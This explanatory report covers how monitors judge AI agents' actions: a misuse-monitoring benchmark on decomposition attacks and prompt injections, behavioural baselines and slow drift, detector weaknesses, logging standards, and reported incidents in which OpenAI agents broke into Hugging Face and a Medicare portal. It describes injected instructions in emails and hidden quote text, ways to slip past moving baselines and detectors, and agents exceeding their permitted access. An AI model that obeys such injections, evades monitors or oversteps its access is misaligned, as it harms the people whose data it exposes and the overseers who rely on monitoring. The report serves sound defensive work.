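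Providers can also control how people use the answers. For example, a provider could run security tools in its own isolated environment and let them act only on systems the customer is authorised to test. The customer never receives the tools, so they can't combine them elsewhere. Ordinary chatbot answers are much harder to control because anyone can copy them into a document.

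## How can a monitor judge an AI agent's actions during a long task?

A chatbot's provider can't see how people use its answers, but whoever runs an AI agent can see each of its actions and may be able to stop it. An agent run therefore provides better evidence of harm than a chat does. But the monitor also has to deal with more people and programs that can influence the agent.

### Instructions from several directions

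An agent works in a loop. The model reads a record of everything that has happened so far, then writes a message or calls a tool, such as a web search or an email program. The tool's result is added to the record, and the model reads the whole record again. After an hour the record may contain the user's requests, a dozen web pages and a few emails, and an instruction in any of them could change what the agent does next.

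To catch a prompt injection, a monitor has to read the tools' results as well as the user's messages, and also check how the agent responds to them. Suppose two agents open the same email, which contains an instruction for any AI system reading it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. One agent ignores the instruction and writes the summary its user wanted. The other forwards the inbox. Both runs contain the same malicious text, so a monitor can tell them apart only by what the agents did.

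In a decomposition attack, the user supplies the instructions, but the damage happens only when the agent acts on them. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, researchers at Oxford, therefore argue in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that a monitor should judge the agent's actions regardless of where the danger comes from. They tested the idea on about 6,200 agent runs covering both threats and published the results in October 2026.

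### Three choices in designing a monitor

Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by three choices:

- The view is the part of the run that the monitor sees, which may be the latest message or everything so far.
- The cadence is how often it checks. It might score every message, or only those the agent writes.
- The scoring rule sets what it rates and how. Here the monitors gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10.

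If σ_t is the score at message t and θ is the alarm threshold, the first flag comes at

F = the first checked message t at which σ_t ≥ θ.

A monitor can fail because it checks at the wrong points in a task. If it checks only the user's messages and the tools' results, it can't flag the agent's own decisions, however accurately it scores those messages and results.

The monitor's view is also limited to what the operator controls. If one agent divides a task among several others, no helper's run contains the whole plan, so the best place to watch is the run of the agent that assigns the work. In the GTG-1002 campaign, an outside program assigned the work, so Anthropic had no such run to watch.

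Pramod and colleagues compared 17 set-ups. Fourteen were general language models with different instructions, and three used ready-made safety classifiers. Four of the set-ups show the main differences:

| Monitor | What it sees | When it checks | What it rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest action | the agent's current message | each agent message | the action in that message |
| Content | everything so far | every message | the intent of all the tasks together |
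| Action in context | everything so far | each agent message | the agent's current action |
| Quotations | passages picked from everything so far | each agent message | how suspicious the agent is |

The last of these needs two steps. One model picks out at least five passages relevant to whether the agent is behaving suspiciously, and a second model scores the agent using only those passages and the user's first message.

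### How the runs were made

The runs come in four groups:

- 1,165 runs start from DecomposedHarm, the collection of split tasks that Chen, Joshi and colleagues made. In 582 of them the requests add up to something harmful, and in 583 they don't.
- 582 runs are harder versions of the harmful ones, with unrelated harmless requests inserted into about half of the gaps.
- 1,644 runs copy a harmful run up to a certain point, where the agent refuses to go on.
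- 2,828 runs start from AgentDojo, a collection of tests in which agents meet injected instructions during office work, banking, travel booking and Slack chats. The agent obeys the injection in 1,881 runs and ignores it in 947.

Gemma 4, an open model from Google, generated almost everything that the two source collections did not supply, including the agent's responses, its tool calls and the simulated tool results. For the injection runs, it continued real recordings from around the point where the agent received the malicious instruction.

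### The harm window

A useful flag has to come at a useful time, so Pramod and colleagues marked a harm window in each harmful run:

W = [E, X]

E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful, and X (O_exec in the paper) is the tool call that completes the attacker's goal. The monitor's first flag counts as a success if it falls in the window from E to X, as early if it comes before E, and as late if it comes after X.

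Their example is a run of 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71, in which a user splits the theft of a company's financial data into small requests. By message 14, the agent has researched the company and drafted an email meant to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. Nobody has received the email yet, so the window hasn't opened. It opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The agent then collects the passwords and logs in as an employee. At message 67 it announces that it will send the stolen data to the attacker, and at message 68 it makes the tool call to send it, so a flag at message 71 would be too late.

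All flags inside the window count equally, but an earlier flag would have been more useful here. A flag at message 25 could have protected the passwords, but by message 67 it could have stopped only the final transfer.

This window covers 44 messages, compared with a median of 10 for decomposition attacks and 2 for injections. In an injection, the agent typically decides to obey the injected instruction in one message and calls the tool in the next, so a monitor that checked the agent's work every few minutes would usually be too late to stop the attack.

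### Judging the action or the content

With Gemma 4 as the monitoring model, the four set-ups gave these results. The last two columns show the best each could do while flagging at most 10% of harmless runs:

| Monitor | Threat | AUC | Recall | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest action | decomposition | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Content | decomposition | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Action in context | decomposition | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
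| Quotations | decomposition | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |
| Latest action | injection | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Content | injection | 0.52 | – | – |
| Action in context | injection | 0.99 | over 99% | 95% |
| Quotations | injection | 0.99 | over 99% | 90% |

The content monitor was the best of the four at recognising decomposition attacks but little better than guessing on injections. At every threshold where it flagged anything, it flagged at least 63% of harmless injection runs. Nine other content monitors, which used Chen, Joshi and colleagues' instructions, did about as badly, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.59.

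The reason is the same as in the example of the two inboxes. Every injection run in the benchmark contains the malicious instruction, including the harmless runs where the agent ignored it. This makes the test hard for content monitors by design. A security team might want every attempted injection flagged. But if each flag stopped the agent, anyone could interrupt someone else's work by sending them an email with a malicious instruction in it.

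The content monitor and the action-in-context monitor both read the whole run, but asking about the action instead of the content raised the AUC on injections from 0.52 to 0.99 and lowered it on decomposition attacks by about 0.01. Context still mattered, because an action such as a bank transfer looks the same whether or not the user asked for it. The monitor that saw only the latest action put far fewer of its flags in the window.

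The size of the monitoring model mattered more for injections than for decomposition attacks. Pramod and colleagues ran the action-in-context monitor on four sizes of Qwen3.5, another open model. The share of injections it flagged in the window rose from 26% with 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 59% with 4 billion, 77% with 9 billion and 94% with 27 billion. Its AUC on decomposition attacks rose only from 0.90 with the smallest model to 0.95 with the largest. An operator who tested a small monitor only on decomposition attacks could therefore overlook how many injections it misses.

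### Flags that come too early

On decomposition attacks, even the best of these monitors raised its first flag within the window only half the time. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. The content monitor flagged 57% of harmful runs before the agent had committed to any harm.

Some of those flags were only slightly too early. The content monitor checks the user's messages, and it often flagged the request just before the agent agreed to it. When Pramod and colleagues allowed flags up to four messages early, the share that counted rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they compared. Of the 21 early flags they read, many concerned preparation that caused no direct harm, and one came before anything harmful had appeared.

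As with TurnGate, blocking too early matters mainly because it can interrupt honest people, and the 10% limit already covers harmless runs that a monitor interrupts. Early flags are therefore less of a problem than they appear from the timing scores, as long as the harmless runs in the test resemble real work. They do leave a human reviewer with weaker evidence, such as a draft email instead of a sent one.

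Refusals caused a different kind of error. With most monitoring models, monitors that judged actions flagged 28 to 48% of the runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, even though no harm followed. The content monitor usually gave the refusal a score of at least 8 out of 10, apparently because refusals mention the harm the agent is declining to do. An agent that has just refused doesn't need to be stopped, but a provider that keeps account histories may still want to know about the harmful request.

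### Simulated tools and a generous allowance

A false-positive rate of 10% is high for a working service. If agents complete 10,000 harmless runs in a day, a monitor within this limit can flag up to 1,000 of them. Earlier research on supervising AI agents allowed 2%. Pramod and colleagues chose 10% because most of their monitors could not get as low as 2%. They checked three monitors on two threats with Gemma 4, and five of the six combinations had no threshold that met the 2% limit.

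This happens when scores bunch at the top of the scale. If 5% of harmless runs score 10 out of 10, even the highest possible threshold, 10, will flag those 5%.

The thresholds were also fitted to the same harmless runs used to measure false alarms. When Pramod and colleagues set them on separate runs instead, the share of attacks flagged in the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average for decomposition attacks and by less than one point for injections.

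Attacks go unusually smoothly when the tools are simulated. In the example, employees replied with their passwords and the company's portal accepted the login. On a real network, some of those steps would probably have failed, leaving the monitor a messier record. The list of 25 tools also included one called "create_virus". No ordinary product would offer such a tool, and any run that used it would be easier to recognise.

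Gemma 4 was given the attacker's goal when it wrote the agent's part, so its wording might have revealed the goal. Pramod and colleagues tested this by having it rewrite 50 harmful runs without the goal. The content monitor flagged 42 of the originals and 40 of the rewrites, which suggests that the wording hadn't affected detection much.

The timing scores depend on where the window opens, which is often debatable. For the decomposition attacks, Claude Opus 5 chose the message where the window opened. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 runs labelled harmful, and Pramod and colleagues left those runs out of the timing scores. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated 40 runs and chose the same message in 27 of them.

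The attackers in these runs don't respond to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues say good results here suggest that a monitor would catch unintentional breaches of a security policy, but give no evidence of how well it would work against someone trying to get past it.

### Monitoring a run as it develops

OpenAI reached a similar view about sequences of actions after limited internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods. Many controls on AI assistants deal with one action at a time, by blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the model sometimes took steps that looked acceptable separately but led to results nobody would have approved.

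OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole run as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is crossing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the monitor and other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It gives no counts, and an agent doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay. OpenAI also says it has been tuning the system to interrupt people less often, but it doesn't publish a false-positive rate.

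An agent can also drift from its task without doing anything that looks like an attack. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a workshop paper, proposes a running score for how far a dialogue has drifted from what the user wanted, even when each step looks correct. The score had a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings. However, by design it moves in only one direction as the dialogue grows. If it can only rise, a long task is more likely than a short one to reach any fixed alarm level, even if the agent stays honest.

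### How long detection took in two incidents

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' systems while working on tasks OpenAI had set. No outside attacker directed them, so neither incident falls under the two threats the benchmark covers. A monitor that judges actions might still have detected the intrusions, because this kind of monitoring doesn't depend on identifying the source of the danger, but nobody has tested the benchmark's monitors on runs like these.

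The dates show how far detection and reporting can lag behind an agent:

| | Hugging Face intrusion | Medicare portal access |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| When the affected organisation noticed | the week of 13 July | 11 September, on reading OpenAI's email |
| When OpenAI noticed | alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | by 12 August |
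| When OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| When the public learned of it | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 24 September, from Australia's prime minister |

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, found the July intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security software uses a language model to sort real warnings from daily noise, and several warnings taken together revealed the break-in, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it did not know which model was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

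According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the company's own alert came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. The alert was for unusual activity on OpenAI's network, which a tool can recognise only by comparing it with usual behaviour. At first, nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face.

On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool flagged activity that responders traced to agents in a security evaluation. The people reading the alert did not see how serious it was, and the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline, but it resumed these evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these alerts as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

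The agents had also run without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. In one of these safeguards, a second model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions before the agent carries them out. In preliminary tests after the intrusion, OpenAI found that this review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew these runs were harmful, and it gives no figure for false alarms.

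Detection took much longer in the Medicare case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, the agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

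OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing records of past runs. NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Appear Before Australian Senate's AI Inquiry* also reports that OpenAI said it learned of the access only in August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia another 29 days later, at an address meant for tips from the public. Its staff read the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. A better monitor could have shortened the first 54 days, but the rest of the delay came from people deciding what to do and whom to tell.

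Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said its response "was not good enough" and that it should have given notice sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the access without OpenAI's email.

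Searching old runs for similar cases is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI is using AI models to review about 50 petabytes of data, which takes around 7,000 dedicated processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day. The company has so far notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

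## How does a monitor learn what is normal, and what if normal shifts slowly?

A monitor records how an account or agent behaves for a while, summarises this as a baseline of normal behaviour, and compares later behaviour against it. If the baseline keeps updating, a slow enough change becomes part of it and never looks unusual, but without updates the monitor soon raises alarms about work that has changed for good reasons.

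### An account's past and its peers

Security teams watched people in this way long before they had AI agents, a practice called user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). The research firm Gartner published a guide to the market in 2014. Since then, security has been the best-known use, especially finding data leaks and insider threats, according to *Protection of an information system by artificial intelligence* (2018). *PHOENI2X* (2023) explains that the word "entity" means the method covers things such as IT systems as well as people.

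A simple version measures how far today's behaviour is from the average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is today's count, μ is the usual average, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count normally varies. If a bookkeeper opens 20 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 5, and opens 45 today, z is 5, which is very unusual for her. But if the other bookkeepers also opened about 45 files, the increase may just be due to the end of the tax year.

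Differences from peers are weak evidence on their own, because people with the same job title often do different work. In *ProvAgent* (2026), a language model investigates alerts by comparing the suspect with its closest match and with harmless peers. The model is instructed not to treat a difference as an anomaly unless the behaviour itself looks anomalous.

### What to measure in an agent

Security vendors are now extending UEBA to AI agents. Exabeam claims to have been the first to do so, according to BetaNews' *Exabeam delivers greater insight into behavior of AI agents*. Five kinds of feature are useful:

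- **Tools called.** An agent that summarises documents has little reason to start sending emails.
- **Data volume.** This could be the number of files an agent reads or the amount of data it sends elsewhere.
- **Systems reached.** A finance agent normally opens the accounting system, but not the personnel files.
- **Sequence of steps.** Reading a customer's record and then replying to the customer is routine. Reading a thousand records and then compressing them is not.
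- **Error rate.** Many refused requests may mean that an agent is trying systems it has no permission to use, or only that somebody has changed a password.

Working hours are a less useful baseline for agents than for people. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a security executive at Exabeam points out that an agent may legitimately work at 3 a.m. and contact dozens of services within seconds. In the GTG-1002 campaign, several requests per second were evidence that software was doing the work, but a monitor learns very little from the same speed when an account is already known to belong to an agent.

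Time can still matter if the agent has its own schedule. Simon Hunt, chief product officer at Securonix, another vendor, includes unusual operating times among the signs worth investigating. If an agent has made a backup at 2 a.m. every night for a year, a backup at noon would be unusual.

Some agents don't run long enough for a monitor to learn what is normal for them. In *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), a security chief gives the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A monitor would have to compare such an agent with others that do the same job.

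### Learning the order of steps

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that learns the normal order of an agent's tool calls from past runs. The paper's example is an agent that reads a patient's symptoms and recommends hospital departments. It first looks up keywords, then analyses the description, and finally calls a tool for each department.

TraceAegis arranges the tools in levels. A tool on one level leads to tools on the next, and the agent can call tools on the same level in any order. For example, it can call orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, but only after looking up the symptoms. TraceAegis also checks the meaning of the steps, so a run fails if the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, even if the order of steps is familiar.

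The monitor needs only the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. Liu and colleagues tested it on two artificial workplaces, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. The F1 scores were 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for company purchasing.

TraceAegis is designed so that new runs can add to the relationships it has learned but can't remove any. This keeps the monitor from losing a rare but legitimate procedure. But if a hijacked run gets into the history by mistake, the monitor may accept the same sequence of steps from then on.

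### Three per cent more each day

Suppose an agent reads 100 files a day, then starts reading 3% more each day. The monitor raises an alarm when a day's count reaches 1.5 times the mean of the previous seven days.

| Day | Files read | Compared with the previous seven days | Compared with a fixed 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 14 | 151 | 1.12 | **1.51** |
| 30 | 243 | 1.12 | **2.43** |
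| 60 | 589 | 1.12 | **5.89** |

The alarm based on the seven-day average never sounds, because each day's extra files raise that average. By day 60, the agent has read almost 17,000 files instead of 6,000. An alarm that uses a fixed reference of 100 files sounds on day 14.

The seven-day rule can miss faster growth too. If the number of files read grew by 11% a day, the ratio would stay just below 1.5, even though the agent would be reading more than 52,000 files a day after 60 days. Averaging over 30 days would detect the 3% daily rise during its fourth week, but would still miss a rise of 2% a day.

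The fixed reference causes trouble when the work legitimately grows. If the agent's team takes on twice as many customers and the agent needs 200 files a day, the alarm sounds every day until someone changes the reference. The seven-day rule would sound for three days and then accept the new level. (It would do the same for an attacker who doubled the count overnight.)

One compromise is to keep the reference fixed until a person has checked the change, then move it to the new level. In the example, this would mean four reviews in 60 days, on days 14, 28, 42 and 56. The reviewer should also see the original figure of 100. Otherwise, each rise of about half could look like ordinary growth, and the reviewer might not notice that the figure had increased fivefold overall.

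A fixed reference can be a set of inputs as well as a count. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing the meaning of current inputs with that of trusted inputs from training or from a checked set of examples. A running total like the one used within conversations could also detect the 3% rise, but it too needs a fixed figure for an ordinary day.

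### Finding the cause

An alarm on day 14 shows that the agent is reading more files but doesn't explain why. There are four main possibilities:

| Cause | Typical pattern | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | One agent or account changes | The agent collects data its task doesn't need, or sends it somewhere new |
| New model version | Many agents change on the day of the update | The old version behaves differently on the same tasks |
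| New task | One agent or team changes after a new assignment | The person responsible confirms the work, and the extra files fit it |
| Corrupted data or memory | Agents that share the same material change | The behaviour stops when someone removes the suspect entry |

Comparing an agent with its peers helps to narrow down why its behaviour changed. If forty agents with different jobs all start reading more files on the morning of an update, the update is a more likely cause than forty simultaneous attacks. A security team can test this by giving the old and new versions the same tasks several times, provided somebody recorded which version each agent was using.

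An update to a tool can also change an agent's behaviour. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a monitor that compares a tool's recent behaviour with its behaviour in an earlier period and scores the change from 1 to 5. The monitor's instructions note that new web domains or a different number of tools can be harmless. The monitor also checks for warning signs such as a sudden increase in errors, access to sensitive files and requests for secret keys.

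To recognise a new task, the security team needs to know what somebody asked the agent to do and whose permissions it used. An agent may open systems that the person who assigned the work never uses, so that person's habits are a poor guide to the agent's behaviour.

Corrupted memory is easier to test by experiment. Many agents keep notes from earlier tasks, and an attacker may be able to plant a false one. *DriftGuard* (2026) neutralises a memory entry and compares what the agent does with and without the entry's influence, including which tool it chooses, what details it gives the tool, and the sequence of steps it takes.

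For example, a planted note might tell an agent to send a copy of every invoice to an outside address. With the note, the agent emails two people instead of one. Because harmless notes also change what an agent does, DriftGuard then checks whether an attack succeeded, whether the agent broke a policy, and whether it completed the user's task.

If a system keeps learning from users' ratings, an attacker can also corrupt the model itself by submitting false ratings that gradually change how it behaves. Removing a note would not reverse this, so the team would need to compare the system with a version from before the false ratings.

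A reviewer needs separate evidence of misuse, because after the other three causes are ruled out, the behaviour could still be an ordinary fault. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a collection of real agent runs, labels anomalies such as ignoring an error or relying on weak evidence, which can both happen without an attacker. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ recommends looking at what happened before and after an attempted access. On day 14, a reviewer could check whether the extra files ended up in the user's report or on an unfamiliar server.

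The causes can overlap, too. An attacker might use corrupted memory to misuse an agent, or begin the misuse just after an update, when people expect the agent's behaviour to change.

### How well detectors work on agents

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) independently tested detectors that use several of these features. Most of the detectors learned from labelled attacks as well as normal runs, so this wasn't a test of baselines alone.

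The detectors were trained on *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent runs. It includes runs in which an agent resists a prompt injection and harmless runs that resemble attacks. One detector combined the number of calls to each tool with general features, such as the length of the run and of the tools' outputs, and had an AUC of 0.88.

If 2% of runs contained a successful hijack, only 7.6% of this detector's flags would be correct. That percentage depends heavily on the kind of harmless runs, because the detector flagged 12% of ordinary ones but 39% of those that resembled attacks.

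Unfamiliar tools also caused false alarms. A second detector, which used the sequence of tool calls, flagged 4.5% of harmless runs when all the tools were known. When Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool's name, it flagged 74%. Its training had included no unknown tools, and it treated them as a sign of attack. Hiding some tool names during training almost eliminated the increase. An organisation that gives its agents a new tool could face the same problem.

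An attacker could also manipulate some of the features. In AgentDrift, attacked runs tended to have shorter tool outputs. Adding 1,200 characters to the attacker's text reduced the first detector's recall from 77% to 3% and the sequence detector's from 68% to zero. Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether agents would still obey the longer text.

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift worked on recorded runs from AgentDojo, where their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, close to chance. A detector that read the full text scored almost perfectly when it was trained and tested on the same collection, whichever of the two was used, but it had apparently learned artifacts of how the researchers made the data. For example, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's ordinary training runs but fewer than 5% of the attacked ones.

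This makes high scores on a single benchmark hard to interpret. *DriftNet* (2026) reports a recall of 98.5% on AgentDrift, a collection created by the same two researchers. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt DriftNet's design and got an AUC of 0.998 on AgentDrift but 0.48 on AgentDojo. They could not test the original because its code was unavailable.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor that needed no training on either collection, did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUC of 0.93. It uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Knowing the task may be more useful than knowing what other agents usually do, although AlignmentCheck's developers had also evaluated it on AgentDojo. AlignmentCheck still produced many false alarms. If 2% of runs were hijacked, between 5% and 32% of its flags would be correct, depending on the language model and the collection.

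Abbasi and colleagues also reviewed eleven earlier evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test cases, far more than most organisations would expect. Neither these evaluations nor the new study tested a gradual shift in one agent's behaviour over weeks. The arithmetic of the 3% example shows how an attacker could escape a moving baseline, but there is little evidence of how well real products would detect this.

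### What security teams say about their baselines

In November 2026, Pogorelec reported for Help Net Security on a survey by Abnormal AI, a security company. The survey covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, according to IT Brew's *Security professionals have a hard time defining ‘normal’ agent behavior*.

Nearly half of respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for AI agents, while about two in five called theirs very or extremely effective. The reported share who struggle is 43.6% in IT Brew and 46% in Geller (2026), *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents*.

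Some of the survey answers are hard to reconcile. About 72% of respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software identities than from people, yet 76% had baselines for people's sign-ins and only about half had them for AI agents. The survey measured what people believed about their monitoring, not how many attacks it caught. Abnormal AI also has a commercial interest in the subject, since *The Full AI Security Suite from Abnormal* invites customers to join a waiting list for a product that monitors agents.

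Many organisations can't even separate an agent's activity from a person's. In a survey by the vendor Palo Alto Networks, 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens, according to Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026). An agent that works under an engineer's login has no baseline of its own and distorts the engineer's, so someone who stole the login could read hundreds of files at 3 a.m. without looking unusual.

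## What must monitoring tools record?

Monitoring tools have to record who or what acted, in what order, on whose instructions, with which permissions and with what result. When an agent works under an engineer's own login, the log doesn't show which of them acted. The records can be kept in different systems as long as an investigator can join them.

The table lists the main kinds of record. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a product builder gives the model before any user writes to it.

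| Record | Question it answers | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and session identifiers | Which person, account or agent did this, and in which conversation? | Whether two requests came from one person or two strangers |
| Order and time | What came first, and how soon did the next step follow? | Whether the agent read a suspicious page before it acted or afterwards |
| Model and system-prompt version | Which model answered, and under which standing instructions? | Whether an update changed the behaviour |
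| Retrieved material and its origin | What did the agent read, and who supplied it? | Whether the user or a stranger's web page gave the instruction |
| Tool calls with arguments and results | What exactly did the agent do? | Whether the agent did what its answer claims |
| Permissions in force | What could the agent do at that moment, and who allowed it? | Whether the agent got around a control or used access that somebody had given it |
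| Filter decisions | What did each safeguard check and decide? | Whether a safeguard missed the attack or a person overrode it |
| Links between parent and child agents | Which agent assigned this piece of work? | Whether several small tasks belong to one plan |
| Outcomes in outside systems | What changed as a result? | Whether an email arrived, a payment went through or a login worked |

Tools have to record some of these facts at the moment of the action. An administrator may tighten an agent's permissions the day after an incident, and a log that holds only the current settings would then make it look as if the agent had bypassed a control. The owner of a web page can also remove a hidden instruction after an agent has read it.

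### One incident, recorded twice

Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent for its correspondence. On Monday Priya, an employee, asks it to summarise three plumbers' quotes and tell the tenants of one building when the work will start. On Wednesday a tenant complains that a stranger knew the front door code.

The agency first looks at a log of prompts and answers, which has two entries for that task:

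- **10:02:11** Priya's account asks for the summary and the message to tenants.
- **10:02:58** The agent gives the summary and says it has told the tenants.

This log shows that somebody using Priya's account asked for ordinary work and that the agent said it had finished. The code might have leaked through the agent, Priya or a tenant, and nothing in the log makes any one of these more likely than the others.

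The fuller record of the same 47 seconds looks like this:

| Time | Record |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Priya's account makes the request. The agent runs on model version 4.2 with system prompt 17. |
| 10:02:15 | The agent starts a child agent and tells it to read the quotes. |
| 10:02:19 | The child opens the third quote, an attachment from an outside email address. White text on the white page tells AI systems to send that address the building's contact sheet "for scheduling". |
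| 10:02:20 | A filter gives the quote a suspicion score of 0.3 and lets it through. Its alarm level is 0.8. |
| 10:02:31 | The child returns its summary, including the line about the contact sheet. |
| 10:02:40 | The agent calls the email tool, with the outside address as the recipient and the contact sheet as the attachment. It has permission to email anyone. |
| 10:02:42 | The recipient's mail server accepts the message. |
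| 10:02:55 | The agent emails the tenants about the work. |
| 10:02:58 | The agent answers Priya. |

Now the agency can establish that this was a prompt injection. The instruction came from the third quote, the child passed it on, and the agent followed it. The contact sheet, which includes the door code, reached an outside mail server. The agent used a permission it already had, so changing Priya's password would not help, and the agency should instead limit whom the agent can email.

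A single missing record can change how the agency interprets the incident. Without the child's steps, the agent would seem to have decided by itself to email a stranger. Without the origin of the quote, the agency couldn't rule out that Priya wrote the hidden line. Without the mail server's reply, it wouldn't know whether the contact sheet had been sent outside the agency.

Even the fuller record doesn't show who wrote the hidden text, since an attacker may have taken over a real plumber's email account. It doesn't rule out that Priya had somebody send the quote. It also doesn't prove that the stranger got the code from this email, because a tenant could have passed it on.

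### What the standards ask for

Several bodies have published guidance on what to record, with different aims. ETSI (2025), a European standards body, sets security requirements for AI systems in EN 304 223. *Statement 38*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, applies to government agencies. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a checklist from OWASP, a non-profit software security group. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems similar to ATT&CK, recommends logging as defence AML.M0024.

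*Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, from the open-source project OpenTelemetry, has the narrower purpose of giving software makers common names for the fields in a log. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026), is an international standard still in draft. The NIST report by Rao and colleagues, AI 800-4, collects problems and open questions but sets no requirements. The people they consulted repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor.

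The details below come from chapter 13 of an earlier OWASP draft, *C13 Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection*. The current version, 1.0, covers monitoring in chapter 12.

| Document | Recording | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Requires logs of system and user actions; recommends a log of changes to system prompts | Recommends analysing logs for anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour over time |
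| OWASP AISVS (draft chapter) | User, session, model version, system-prompt version, filter decisions and other metadata | Known attack patterns at level 1, unusual behaviour at level 2, whole conversations at level 3 |
| MITRE ATLAS AML.M0024 | Inputs, outputs, agents' steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and agent identity | Notes that monitoring logs can help to detect threats, but sets no method |
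| OpenTelemetry | Fields for the agent, conversation, model and data source; message text is optional | None |
| ISO/IEC 24970 (draft) | Requirements and a common information model for event logs | Meant for use with a risk management system |
| Australia's *Statement 38* | Suggests logging the AI services in use | Requires monitoring of inputs and outputs for misuse |

ETSI follows the UK code in requiring operators to keep logs but only recommending analysis. The Australian standard does nearly the reverse. Agencies must monitor inputs and outputs for abuse and misuse, while security monitoring "may include" logging. An agency could meet the monitoring requirement with a stateless filter, because that requirement does not call for comparing a request with earlier ones. However, the standard lists anomalies and suspicious activities among the things to watch for when protecting data, and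 the introduction to its *Monitor* stage includes anomaly detection and incident response in effective monitoring.

OWASP's draft comes closest to requiring contextual monitoring. At level 3, a company has to verify that it can detect jailbreaks spread over several turns when no single turn is openly malicious. But OWASP intends level 3 for critical infrastructure and other high-value targets, and recommends at least level 2 for most systems in production. Level 2 covers repeated retries, systematic probing and unusual ratios of output to input, which were a sign in the GTG-1002 campaign.

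Another level 3 requirement in the draft separates sudden, unexplained changes in behaviour from gradual, expected ones, and defines a route to the security team only for the sudden ones. If an attacker's agent reads 3% more files each day, the increase could be wrongly classed as gradual and expected.

### Metadata or the text itself

The OWASP draft's logging rules would have left the letting agency without its best evidence. By default, operators log metadata but not prompts or answers. Level 2 allows them to keep the full text only after a security event, such as a filter's alarm, or with the user's explicit consent and a documented legal basis. The filter scored the third quote at 0.3, well below its alarm level, so there was no security event to justify keeping the text, and the hidden line would have been lost.

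The same rule loses evidence of a decomposition attack, because the alarm comes late, if at all, and the requests that led up to it seemed too ordinary to keep. A monitor could hold recent text in temporary memory and save it when an alarm sounds, but this would save only the text still in memory.

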